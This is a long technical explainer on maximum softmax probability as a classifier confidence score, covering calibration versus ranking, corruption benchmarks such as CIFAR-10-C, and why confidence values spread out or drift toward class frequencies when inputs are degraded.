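# Maximum softmax probability as a confidence measure, and why it spreads out on corrupted inputs

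## What maximum softmax probability measures, and what it means for it to spread out

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures how confident a classifier is in its answer. A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or "truck", or a news article "positive" or "negative". Most such networks output a probability for every class, and the MSP is the largest of these. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed MSP as a simple baseline for spotting errors and unfamiliar inputs, and researchers still compare new confidence scores with it.

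On clean inputs that resemble the training data, most MSP values are close to 1. When noise, blur or compression degrades the inputs, the values usually spread over a wider range. Whether this spread counts as the network detecting a problem depends on what exactly is spreading and what MSP is being used for.

### From scores to a confidence value

For an input $x$ and $K$ possible classes, the last layer of the network produces $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class. These are the logits. A logit can be any real number, negative ones included. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum:

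$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}, \qquad \text{MSP}(x) = \max_k \, p_k.$$

Exponentials are always positive, and the division makes the results add to 1, so the outputs have the form of probabilities. Whether they should be interpreted as probabilities is discussed below. The class with the largest logit also gets the largest probability, and that class is the classifier's answer.

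If three classes have logits of 6, 2 and 0, their exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 1.0, which add up to 411.8. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002, so the MSP is 0.980.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The most useful single difference is the logit margin, the winning logit minus the runner-up, which in the example is 6 − 2 = 4. With only two classes, the MSP is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so a margin of 4 would give 0.982. The third class in the example lowers this to 0.980.

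The scale of the logits, however, matters a lot. Halving them to (3, 1, 0) leaves the answer the same but lowers the MSP to 0.844. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes what happens when all the logits are multiplied by a common factor. As the factor shrinks towards zero, the output approaches equal probability for every class. As it grows, all the probability moves onto the class with the largest logit, provided there is no tie.

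Those extremes are also the limits of the MSP. It cannot fall below $1/K$, because $K$ numbers that add to 1 cannot all be smaller than their average. The minimum is therefore 0.1 for ten classes and 0.001 for a thousand. The MSP can get arbitrarily close to 1, and computer arithmetic often rounds it to exactly 1. An MSP of 0.4 is impossible with two classes, is fairly low with ten, and indicates a strong preference for one class with a thousand, so comparing values between datasets with different numbers of classes requires care.

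The MSP takes almost no extra computation. The network already produces logits to make its prediction, and taking the largest softmax output requires no second run, labels or retraining. Other confidence scores require more computation. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied a score that checks whether a prediction stays the same under six small changes to the image. It takes seven runs of the network per image, and on their hardware it was 7.9 to 15.2 times slower than a single run.

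### Corruptions and their severity

An input corruption degrades an input without changing its correct label. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard test sets, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They made ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote 15 algorithms to damage these images: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four effects of weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital distortions (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five levels of severity, so ImageNet-C contains 75 damaged versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C was made the same way from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.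 Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, so some later work, including Kalita and Singh, counts 19 types in CIFAR-10-C.

A frog under heavy impulse noise still has the label "frog", so the benchmarks make it easy to compare the MSP and the correctness of the answer on the same image before and after corruption. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) chose CIFAR-10-C for *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* because the task and the list of classes stay fixed while the images get worse. A photograph of an object outside the list is a different problem, because the classifier has no right answer available. Adversarial changes test the worst case, since an attacker searches for them with a particular classifier as the target, while corruptions don't depend on the classifier and test something closer to the average case.

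Severity levels are set within each type of corruption, so two types at the same level may not be equally hard. Fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging across types. The size of the pixel change is not a much better guide to difficulty. In Kalita and Singh's mild set of changes, JPEG compression changed the pixels of CIFAR-10 images about half as much as brightening did, yet it altered 21.7% of the predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightening. Studies also differ in which severities they use. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), for instance, applies every corruption at severity 5 only, so its results are not comparable with an average over all five levels.

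The benchmarks have also aged. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that image collections scraped from the web already contain plenty of blur and JPEG artefacts, so most of ImageNet-C is no longer unfamiliar to models trained on such collections. Recent models' scores on it are levelling off. LAION-C instead uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture out of small tiles that are other pictures. ImageNet-C is still a fair test of unfamiliar inputs for a network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs.

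### Three meanings of "more spread out"

People use the phrase for at least three things, and only one of them is the subject here.

From here on, *spread* means how much the MSP varies from input to input. We can measure it by running a thousand images through the network and taking the standard deviation of their MSP values, or see it in a histogram of those values. For ten classes, the standard deviation is at most 0.45, which occurs when half the values are 0.1 and half are 1.

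A *flat output* concerns a single input. The softmax has shared its probability among many classes, so the MSP for that input is low.

*Draw-to-draw variation* is the slight change in a single image's MSP from one random draw of noise to the next, when the noise strength stays the same.

Some invented values for a ten-class problem show that spread and flatness can come apart:

| Four images | MSP values | Mean | Standard deviation | Where the rest of the probability goes |
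|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.008 | Almost nothing left over |
| Moderately corrupted | 0.99, 0.95, 0.70, 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.191 | One rival class |
| Corrupted beyond recognition | 0.14, 0.13, 0.15, 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.007 | All nine other classes, about evenly |

The unrecognisable images have the flattest outputs in the table but the smallest spread, slightly smaller than that of the clean images. Both histograms would be a single narrow spike, near 0.1 for the unrecognisable images and near 1 for the clean ones. The moderately corrupted images have by far the largest spread, although none of their outputs divides its probability among more than two classes. The standard deviation alone therefore doesn't distinguish clean images from unrecognisable ones, so it should be reported with the mean or, better, the histogram.

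Draw-to-draw variation is easy to confuse with spread because experiments often pool the two. *NSA* (2023), a paper on adding artefacts to images to raise a network's confidence, takes one image from each of ten classes, applies 1,000 noise samples to each, and plots the resulting 10,000 confidence values together for each corruption. The width of each plot therefore reflects both differences between the ten images and differences between draws of noise. Kalita and Singh instead measure each image separately. Their "confidence deviation" is the average absolute difference between an image's clean MSP and its MSP after each of the six small changes, and it was between 0.057 and 0.075 for four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They note that the deviation is about zero if the answer changes from one class to another at equal confidence. Any measure computed from the MSP alone has the same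 limitation, because the MSP is the largest probability and doesn't include which class it belongs to.

### A probability, or a ranking

If a classifier gives an answer with an MSP of 0.8, we can read that as an 80% chance that the answer is right. We can also use the MSP only to rank answers, treating this one as more likely to be right than an answer at 0.6 and less likely than one at 0.9, even if none of these numbers matches the true chance.

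Calibration is the test for use as a probability. In the definition of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a classifier has perfect calibration if, among answers with confidence $p$, the share of correct ones is exactly $p$, for every $p$. Of 100 answers at 0.8, 80 should be right. Since few answers share exactly the same confidence, the usual measure sorts them into bins, for example 0.8 to 0.9, and compares averages. With $n$ answers in all and $|B_m|$ of them in bin $m$, the expected calibration error is

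$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{accuracy in bin } m - \text{mean confidence in bin } m \bigr|.$$

A value of 0 is ideal. The absolute value doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so it helps to also look at overconfidence, which is the mean confidence over all answers minus the accuracy, when that difference is positive.

The standard test of how well a score ranks cases is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The positive cases can be right answers, with wrong answers as the negatives, or clean images, with corrupted images as the negatives. These are separate tests, and a score may do well on one and badly on the other.

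MSP can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse, as a small example shows. A classifier gives ten answers, of which six are right, all with an MSP of 0.99, and four are wrong, all with an MSP of 0.95. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 0.97 would catch every mistake. But the mean confidence is 0.974 and the accuracy is 0.60. With bins of width 0.1, all ten answers fall in the same bin and the ECE is 0.374, which is very poor. If all ten values were 0.60 instead, the ECE would be 0 and the AUROC 0.5, so the MSP would be perfectly calibrated but would not help find the four mistakes.

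*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compares two models in a simulation of 10,000 cases. One is perfectly calibrated, and the other gives the same scores shifted by some amount. Their calibration errors differ, but their AUROCs for detecting errors are identical because the shift does not change the order of the scores. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) treat calibration and ranking as independent requirements and add that the MSP can never satisfy both perfectly. That would require a confidence of 0 for every wrong answer, and the MSP cannot go below $1/K$.

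Many practical uses need only the ranking. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, classified the sentiment of news articles and looked for predictions worth a second opinion. In their collection of Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian news, 13.18% of all predictions were wrong, against 42.22% among the least confident tenth. (They averaged 30 predictions per article to compute confidence, which takes more computation than a plain MSP.) This selection did not require treating the confidence values as probabilities. Jaeger and colleagues make the same argument for cut-offs in general, since one can choose a threshold on held-out data, say to set aside the least confident 20%, without interpreting the number. But a threshold chosen on data of one quality may not work on data of another. In their trial, with a different confidence score on the 100-class dataset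 CIFAR-100, error limits that held on clean images began to fail under corruption.

Whether a wide spread is good or bad depends on how well it matches what the classifier got right. In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed a test for two-class predictions. As Mattei and Loureiro recount, it amounts to finding the factor by which to multiply the logits to best match the outcomes. If the best factor is below 1, the probabilities vary too much; if it is above 1, they show the right pattern but vary too little. On corrupted images, some answers are much more likely to be wrong than others, and a confidence score that stayed in a narrow band would not reflect that.

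Researchers disagree about what to expect from that check. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) find that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards one constant, cautious answer, which would lower the MSP. But *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) holds that networks built with the ReLU, a very common component that replaces negative values with zero, can remain highly confident on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

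## How changes in a network's logits widen the range of confidence values

Noise or blur can change an image's MSP only by changing the logits. A corruption may shrink the logits, which reduces the winning class's lead. It may also add random variation to them, which increases the lead for some images, reduces it for others, and sometimes puts a wrong class ahead. Either effect can widen the range of MSP values, but they affect average confidence very differently.

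### Shrinking all the logits at once

The logits (6, 2, 0) from the earlier example give an MSP of 0.980, and halving them to (3, 1, 0) lowers it to 0.844. Halving again gives (1.5, 0.5, 0). The exponentials are 4.48, 1.65 and 1.00, which add up to 7.13, so the MSP is 0.629. If the logits shrink to zero, the three classes tie at 0.333.

The MSP falls like this for any set of logits that are not all equal to begin with. Let $s$ be the common factor, and let class 1 be the winner. Then

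$$p_1(s) = \frac{e^{s z_1}}{\sum_j e^{s z_j}}, \qquad \frac{dp_1}{ds} = p_1 \Bigl( z_1 - \sum_j p_j z_j \Bigr).$$

The sum in the brackets is an average of the logits, weighted by the current probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so the bracket is positive whenever the logits differ. The MSP therefore rises with $s$ and falls as $s$ shrinks, and the answer stays the same throughout. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, give the full matrix of softmax derivatives, and the slope above is what that matrix yields when each logit moves in proportion to its own size. (Temperature scaling, a method for correcting confidence, performs the same operation on purpose.)

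The slope varies widely with $s$. For the logits (6, 2, 0), it is 0.085 at $s = 1$, 0.60 at $s = 1/2$ and 1.11 at $s = 1/4$. Halving the logits once lowers MSP by 0.136, and halving them again lowers it by a further 0.215, although the second halving removes only half as much from each logit.

A network's logits can all scale by a single common factor when its features do. The features are the vector of activations that the last layer receives, and the layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of them, with one set of weights per class. If the features keep their pattern but drop to half their strength, every logit halves too. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, prove that the MSP falls as the feature norm (the length of this vector) falls, whatever the weights are. Features tend to shrink on unfamiliar inputs, so the result has some practical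 relevance.

However, most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each class's sum, and the biases don't shrink along with the features. When the features are close to zero, the biases alone determine the output, which may not be evenly split among the classes. Pearce and colleagues looked at the last layers of several trained networks and found mostly small biases, so treating the logits as if they all shrink by a common factor is a fair approximation until the features have nearly vanished.

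A corruption can also change the direction of the feature vector without changing its length, and this may raise the MSP. Pearce and colleagues give an example with three classes and two features. The feature vector (1, 0) produces logits of 0, −1 and 1, and an MSP of 0.665. Turning the vector to (0.9, −0.44), which has almost the same length, produces logits of −0.44, −0.9 and 0.9. The largest logit drops slightly, but the second-largest drops more, so the margin between them grows from 1 to 1.34 and the MSP rises to 0.70.

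This example depends on an awkward arrangement of weights, in which the vectors for two classes point in opposite directions and the third is at right angles to both. If all the weight vectors have the same length and the angles between them are equal, turning the features away from the predicted class's weight vector always lowers the MSP. Pearce and colleagues prove this for two and three classes and, with an approximation, for large numbers of classes. The trained networks they measured come fairly close to this equal-angle arrangement, though the weight vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, are closer together.

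### Why small margins produce a wide spread

With two classes, the MSP depends only on the margin between the two logits, and the curve is nearly flat at large margins. Reducing the margin from 6 to 5 lowers the MSP from 0.9975 to 0.9933, while reducing it from 1 to 0 lowers the MSP from 0.731 to 0.5, a drop about 55 times as large. This flattening near 1 is called softmax saturation.

As a result, the MSP can hide a good deal of variation in the logits. Consider three images in a two-class problem, with margins of 4, 6 and 10, and suppose that a corruption multiplies all three margins by the same factor:

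| Factor | Margins | MSP values | Mean MSP | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6, 10 | 0.982, 0.998, 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.008 |
| 1/2 | 2, 3, 5 | 0.881, 0.953, 0.993 | 0.942 | 0.047 |
| 1/4 | 1, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.731, 0.818, 0.924 | 0.824 | 0.079 |
| 1/8 | 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 | 0.622, 0.679, 0.777 | 0.693 | 0.064 |
| 1/16 | 0.25, 0.375, 0.625 | 0.562, 0.593, 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.037 |

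The first halving of the margins also halves their spread, yet the spread of the MSP grows about sixfold. The three images already had different margins on clean inputs, but saturation squeezed their MSPs into the range between 0.98 and 1. With smaller margins, the MSP is less saturated and the differences show. Shrinking the margins further narrows the spread again, because all three MSPs approach 0.5.

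With more classes, the MSP saturates at larger margins because every other class receives some probability. If all the other classes have equal logits, an MSP of 0.98 requires a margin of 3.9 with two classes, 6.1 with ten and 10.8 with a thousand. With a thousand classes, a margin of 4 gives an MSP of only 0.052. These are worst cases, since the other logits are rarely equal in practice, but the same loss of margin can lower the MSP much more on ImageNet than on a two-class problem.

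As the largest logit grows further above the others, the MSP eventually stops changing. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) describes this "masking effect", which occurs because computers keep a limited number of decimals. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the margin between the logits passes about 17, so a corruption that cut the margin from 30 to 20 would not change the MSP.

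Pearce and colleagues tested how much this rounding matters when distinguishing images like those a network was trained on from images in unrelated datasets. They used entropy, which measures how evenly an output shares its probability among the classes, and recomputed it after dividing the logits by ten to undo the saturation. The AUROC did not change for networks trained from scratch, and it improved by an average of 0.3 percentage points for pre-trained networks. Exact rounding therefore looks like a minor problem, at least in those tests. The spread depends much more on how the curve flattens well before rounding occurs.

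### How much spread a given average allows

The rise and fall in the table is an instance of a general limit. MSP values lie between $1/K$ and 1, so a set of values with a mean close to either end has little room to vary. If $c$ stands for the MSP of one input and $\mu$ for the mean over all inputs, then

$$\text{Var}(c) = (1-\mu)\Bigl(\mu - \tfrac{1}{K}\Bigr) - \text{mean of } (1-c)\Bigl(c - \tfrac{1}{K}\Bigr).$$

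Multiplying out both products confirms this. Neither factor in the last term can be negative, so the variance is at most $(1-\mu)(\mu - 1/K)$. This bound is the Bhatia–Davis inequality. The variance reaches it only if every MSP is either $1/K$ or 1.

For ten classes, confidence ranges from 0.1 to 1, and its largest possible standard deviation depends on its mean. That limit is 0.13 at a mean of 0.98, 0.45 at a mean of 0.55 (the midpoint of the range), and 0.28 at a mean of 0.2. As corruption lowers the mean confidence of a classifier that starts out very confident, the limit on the spread rises until the mean reaches 0.55, then falls.

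A higher ceiling on the spread allows a wider spread but does not guarantee one. If every MSP dropped to exactly 0.55, the spread would be zero. In practice, a corruption harms some images more than others, so the values rarely fall by the same amount. If a classifier is already unsure on clean images, with a mean MSP near 0.55, the ceiling can only fall, and there is no particular reason to expect the spread to grow.

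Measurements by Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, are consistent with this explanation. The researchers sorted the MSP values of a standard ResNet-18 into bins and computed the typical standard deviation within a bin (they report its inverse, which they call sharpness). On CIFAR-10, where the network's accuracy on clean images was 94.3%, the standard deviation rose 70% under noise, from 0.0092 to 0.0157. On the 100-class CIFAR-100, where accuracy on clean images was only 75.8%, it rose 12%, from 0.0162 to 0.0181.

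Within-bin figures are indirect evidence because spread here mostly means movement between bins, which they don't capture. They do tend to be small when values cluster near 1 and larger when values lie anywhere in their bins. The figures therefore suggest that the CIFAR-10 values moved away from 1 under noise, while many of the CIFAR-100 values were not close to 1 even before noise was added.

### What confidence should do when information is lost

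The natural benchmark for how far confidence should fall is an ideal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class given the input. It predicts the most probable class, so its MSP is the true probability that its prediction is correct. Its mean MSP over all inputs therefore equals its accuracy.

The ideal classifier's error rate is the lowest possible on the same inputs and is called the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the standard formula for two classes, in which the Bayes error is the average of the smaller of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the true probability of one class given the input. The ideal classifier's mean MSP is the average of the larger, which equals one minus the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*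 (2022) points out that the formula needs only the true probabilities, so one can estimate the best achievable error without building a classifier.

Among calibrated classifiers, the ideal one has the highest accuracy and therefore the highest mean MSP. A classifier whose mean MSP equals its accuracy is not necessarily ideal. Ushio and colleagues point out that if two equally common classes never overlap, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for everything is perfectly calibrated, although the best possible accuracy is 1.

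Suppose now that a corruption turns each clean image $x$ into a degraded image $x'$, by a process that may be random but does not depend on the label except through the image. Many different clean images could have led to the same $x'$. The ideal probability of class $k$ given $x'$ is the average of $p_k(x)$ over those clean images, weighted by how likely each one is. Taking the maximum of an average gives at most the average of the maxima:

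$$\max_k \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[p_k(x) \mid x'\bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_k \, p_k(x) \mid x'\bigr].$$

This is Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum, which is a convex function. Averaging both sides over all degraded images shows that the ideal classifier's mean MSP cannot rise under corruption. Its accuracy equals its mean MSP, so the two fall together.

For example, suppose there are two classes and two equally common clean images. Class A has probability 0.9 for the first image and 0.2 for the second, so the MSP values are 0.9 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.85. If heavy blur makes the images indistinguishable, the probability of A is 0.55 for both, and the mean MSP drops to 0.55. Accuracy also drops to 0.55, because the best answer is now always A, which is right 90% of the time for the first image and 20% for the second.

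Economists call the same process garbling and study it because it affects the value of information. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) uses the same inequality to prove that, with two possible states of the world, garbling a signal moves an observer's probabilities closer to their mean without changing the mean. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) prove this result and its converse for any finite number of states, as part of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell.

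Losing information draws probabilities together, but it can still spread out the MSP. The theorem concerns the probability of a particular class, whereas the MSP is the probability of whichever class is ahead. When class probabilities move from the two extremes toward the middle, they can become less varied while the MSP becomes more varied. Suppose a two-class network gives class A probabilities of 0.98, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.02 on four clean images. These have a standard deviation of 0.48, but every MSP is 0.98, so the MSP has a standard deviation of zero. After some loss of information, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Their standard deviation falls to 0.29, but the MSP values are now 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

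A corruption should affect the ideal classifier only if it removes information from the image. If a corruption darkens every image by a known amount and no detail disappears, the ideal classifier can undo it, so its accuracy and MSP should stay the same. Lowering an image's resolution destroys detail. Ushio and colleagues discuss CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. People labelled the images after they had been reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, which made the task harder and the labels less certain.

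Human uncertainty is not a good stand-in for the ideal classifier, though. When Ushio and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes, animals and everything else, the minimum error estimated from the human labels was higher than the 0.05% error a network had already achieved on the test images. It is hard to know how much confidence an ideal classifier would lose on real corrupted photographs, so a much simpler setting is more useful for exact numbers.

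### What a fixed model does with added noise

Suppose each input is a single number $x$ from one of two equally common classes. Within each class, $x$ is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, and the mean is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The ideal classifier picks the class whose mean has the same sign as $x$. Its accuracy is 0.977, because it errs only when $x$ falls more than two standard deviations from its class mean in the direction of the other class.

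Its confidence comes from the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities. With two classes this is the difference between the logits, and its size is the margin. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives

$$\log \frac{P(+1 \mid x)}{P(-1 \mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} = 8x.$$

On clean data, mean MSP is 0.977, the same as the accuracy, and the spread is about 0.07.

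Adding independent random noise with a variance of 2 to $x$ raises the variance of each class from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a standard deviation of 1.5. The classes now overlap heavily, and the accuracy of choosing by sign drops to 0.748. The ideal classifier would use the new variance, which makes the log-odds $2x/2.25$, or $0.889x$. *Generalization through variance* (2025), a paper about models that generate images by removing noise, has the same rule for any number of equally common bell-shaped classes. The ideal output is still a softmax, with the noise variance added to that of each class.

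A trained network normally keeps the weights it learned on clean data. The equivalent here is a model that goes on using $8x$. It gives exactly the same answers as the ideal classifier, so it has the same accuracy, but its confidence behaves very differently:

| Standard deviation of each class | Accuracy | Mean MSP, unchanged model | Spread, unchanged model | Mean MSP, ideal model | Spread, ideal model |
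|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (clean) | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.07 | 0.977 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.841 | 0.958 | 0.10 | 0.841 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.748 | 0.963 | 0.09 | 0.748 | 0.14 |
| 5.0 | 0.579 | 0.986 | 0.06 | 0.579 | 0.06 |

At a standard deviation of 1.5, the unchanged model's accuracy has fallen by 23 points, but its confidence has fallen by little more than one point. The spread of its confidence values has grown from 0.07 to 0.09, much less than it should have. About 15% of all its answers are wrong but have an MSP above 0.99.

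The unchanged model's mean MSP never falls below about 0.958, however strong the noise is, because noise moves some values of $x$ towards zero but moves many others further away, on the right side or the wrong one. The average margin increases from 8.1 on clean data to 11.6 with noise. The MSP is low only in a narrow strip around zero, and no amount of noise puts more than a modest share of the inputs there.

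With very strong noise, the unchanged model's confidence rises above its clean level. In the last row, where accuracy is 0.579, the unchanged model has a mean MSP of 0.986 and the ideal model has 0.579, although their spreads are nearly the same. This row exaggerates what can happen with photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range that limits how far noise can push them. The milder rows don't depend on such extreme inputs.

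Pearce and colleagues approximate the average softmax output when the features vary randomly. With two classes, the approximation divides the average margin by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the variance of the margin. They conclude that more variance always means less confidence. That holds for the probability of one fixed class, which in their proof is the correct one. In the noise model, the average probability of the correct class falls from 0.966 to 0.745, close to the approximation's 0.742. But when noise carries an input across the boundary, the MSP switches to the other class and is often high again. The average MSP therefore misses most of the drop in the average probability of the correct class.

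A classifier could use the approximation to correct itself if it had a variance estimate for each input. *TrustMix* (2026) proposes a similar correction that divides the logits by a factor that grows with their estimated variance. A standard network has no such estimate and applies the same scale to every input.

### Shrinkage and noise together

Shrinking the inputs has the opposite effect on the simple model. Suppose a corruption adds no noise but divides every $x$ by four, as a loss of contrast might. The signs stay the same, so the model's answers don't change and its accuracy remains 0.977. The model still multiplies its input by 8, but the result is now only twice the original $x$. The spread of its MSP values rises to 0.11, and its mean MSP falls by 13 points to 0.849, which is well below its accuracy, so the model is now underconfident.

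If the corruption first adds noise that raises the standard deviation to 1.5 and then divides by four, accuracy is 0.748, mean MSP is 0.863 and the spread is about 0.15. Compared with shrinkage alone, adding noise makes the model slightly *more* confident but lowers its accuracy by 23 points. For this amount of noise, only division by nine would make the unchanged model match the ideal one exactly, since 8 divided by 9 is 0.889. Less shrinkage leaves it overconfident, and more leaves it underconfident.

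Corruptions of real images can both shrink margins and add variance to them, and the effect on the MSP depends on the balance between the two. Training on clean images does not tie the amount of shrinkage to the amount of information lost, so confidence may not fall by the right amount. The balance can also differ between networks and types of noise. *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* (2025) tracked the entropy of network outputs as noise increased, on radio data, recorded speech and CIFAR-10 images. Under speckle noise, an ordinary network's entropy stopped rising beyond a noise level of about 0.6. The results also suggested that some training runs produced networks that were more confident on noisy data than on clean data.

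## The view that corruption pulls confidence down towards the class frequencies

If corruption mostly shrinks the logits of real networks and adds little noise to them, confidence should fall predictably as the network's output settles near whatever it produces when its features contribute nothing. Kang and colleagues argue that this usually happens, and that the output settles near what they call the optimal constant solution, which is the prediction with the lowest average training loss when the same prediction is used for every input.

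For an ordinary classifier, the optimal constant solution is the class frequencies in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each would get a probability of 0.1, which is the lowest possible MSP. The MSP would stay higher if some classes were more common than others. Suppose 90% of the skin images in a training set show harmless moles. A network that output the class frequencies for an unreadable image would still have an MSP of 0.9. That confidence would be correct if the corrupted images had the same mix of classes, because answering "harmless" every time would be right 90% of the time. A high MSP on a badly degraded image is therefore not always evidence against this view.

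### The drift across eight datasets

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each on less familiar inputs. Only two tests used artificial corruptions. One used CIFAR-10-C, and the other applied Gaussian blur to UTKFace, a set of face photographs from which the network estimates age. The other six used natural changes. Networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes were tested on sketches and artistic renditions, a network trained on product photographs was tested on clip art, and two networks were tested on subtypes of animals and objects missing from their training data. The last two tests used skin images from patients in other countries and Amazon reviews by other customers. The image networks were convolutional, and the review network was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

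To score how unfamiliar a set of test images was, Kang and colleagues passed the images through a separate network and trained a linear classifier to tell them from the training images. The score is the average probability the classifier gave to the test images being test images. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. This measures how recognisable a change is, which is not quite the same as how much harm it does. They point out that a test set made up of one particular kind of training image would get a high score even though the network would handle it well.

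They measured the distance from an output $p$ to the class frequencies $q$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

With ten equally common classes, the distance is 2.30 when one class has all the probability and 0 when every class has 0.1. They computed it for each input and then averaged, and the order matters. Imagine ten noisy photographs of cars that a network confidently assigns to ten different classes. The *average output* is perfectly even, although the network is certain about every image. The average distance is still 2.30, so this measure doesn't mistake scattered errors for caution. (Some of the paper's illustrations do plot average outputs, and they are weaker evidence for that reason.)

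The distance cannot replace the MSP, though. An output split equally between two of ten classes has an MSP of 0.5 and a distance of 1.61. An output with 0.6 on one class and the rest shared evenly among the other nine has a higher MSP but a distance of only 0.75. The MSP must be close to its minimum only when the distance is close to zero.

As the unfamiliarity score rose, predictions clearly moved closer to the optimal constant solution, and this held fairly consistently across the datasets, the architectures and three kinds of loss. The results for networks that predict a number together with a standard deviation matter most for the argument. Their predicted standard deviation grew, as it should if the network is falling back on the wide range of values in the training data. If unfamiliar inputs simply made all outputs smaller, the standard deviation would have shrunk too.

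The Amazon result deserves less weight than the others. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network misclassified. Wrong answers tend to have lower confidence even on familiar data, so this selection alone would move the average towards the class frequencies.

### How features fade on the way through a network

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by following the features through the layers. A weight matrix responds strongly to some directions in feature space and hardly at all to others. After training, the features of ordinary images lie mostly along the directions that the next layer responds to. The researchers measured the share of a feature vector's squared length in those directions. The share fell as they rotated MNIST handwritten digits further and as they added more noise to CIFAR-10 images.

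Whatever lies outside those directions adds almost nothing to the next layer's input, so the signal gets weaker. This loss compounds, so if four layers in a row each passed on 80% of the strength they pass on for a clean image, the final features would have 41% of their normal strength. The measurements fit this pattern. In the later layers, the product of weights and features was consistently smaller for more heavily rotated or noisy inputs, and the drop grew towards the output.

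As the signal fades, the bias terms make up more of the output, because they are the same for every input. To isolate the biases' effect, Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer to zero and ran the rest of the network. The output was close to the optimal constant solution. For an ordinary classifier trained on balanced classes, this is a weak test, since any network with small biases will give roughly equal probabilities. They also tested a network that predicts rewards, and the biases again matched the best constant prediction, which for that network is far from zero for most outputs.

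The same fading appeared in a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, when it was given sketches and renditions. It also appeared in small networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither. (These are standard steps that rescale activations during a network's computation.)

Kang and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified case, deep ReLU networks with two classes, no biases and inputs of limited size. The networks are trained on an exponential loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem assumes that a smaller network with bounded weights can separate the training data by a margin of at least 1. The proof also assumes that training the deeper, wider network leads to the smallest weights that achieve this margin. Each weight matrix is then close to rank one, so it responds to essentially a single direction.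 If the features of unfamiliar inputs have little strength along that direction at any one layer, the theorem limits the average size of the output.

As printed, that limit is too loose to force the output on unfamiliar inputs below its usual level. It includes a term that tends to 1 as the network gets deeper, and 1 is also the margin that the network has to reach on its training data. An earlier line of the proof has a tighter version of the term, which tends to zero. Even with that version, the theorem only shows what follows if corrupted images miss the important direction, and measurements are needed to tell whether they do.

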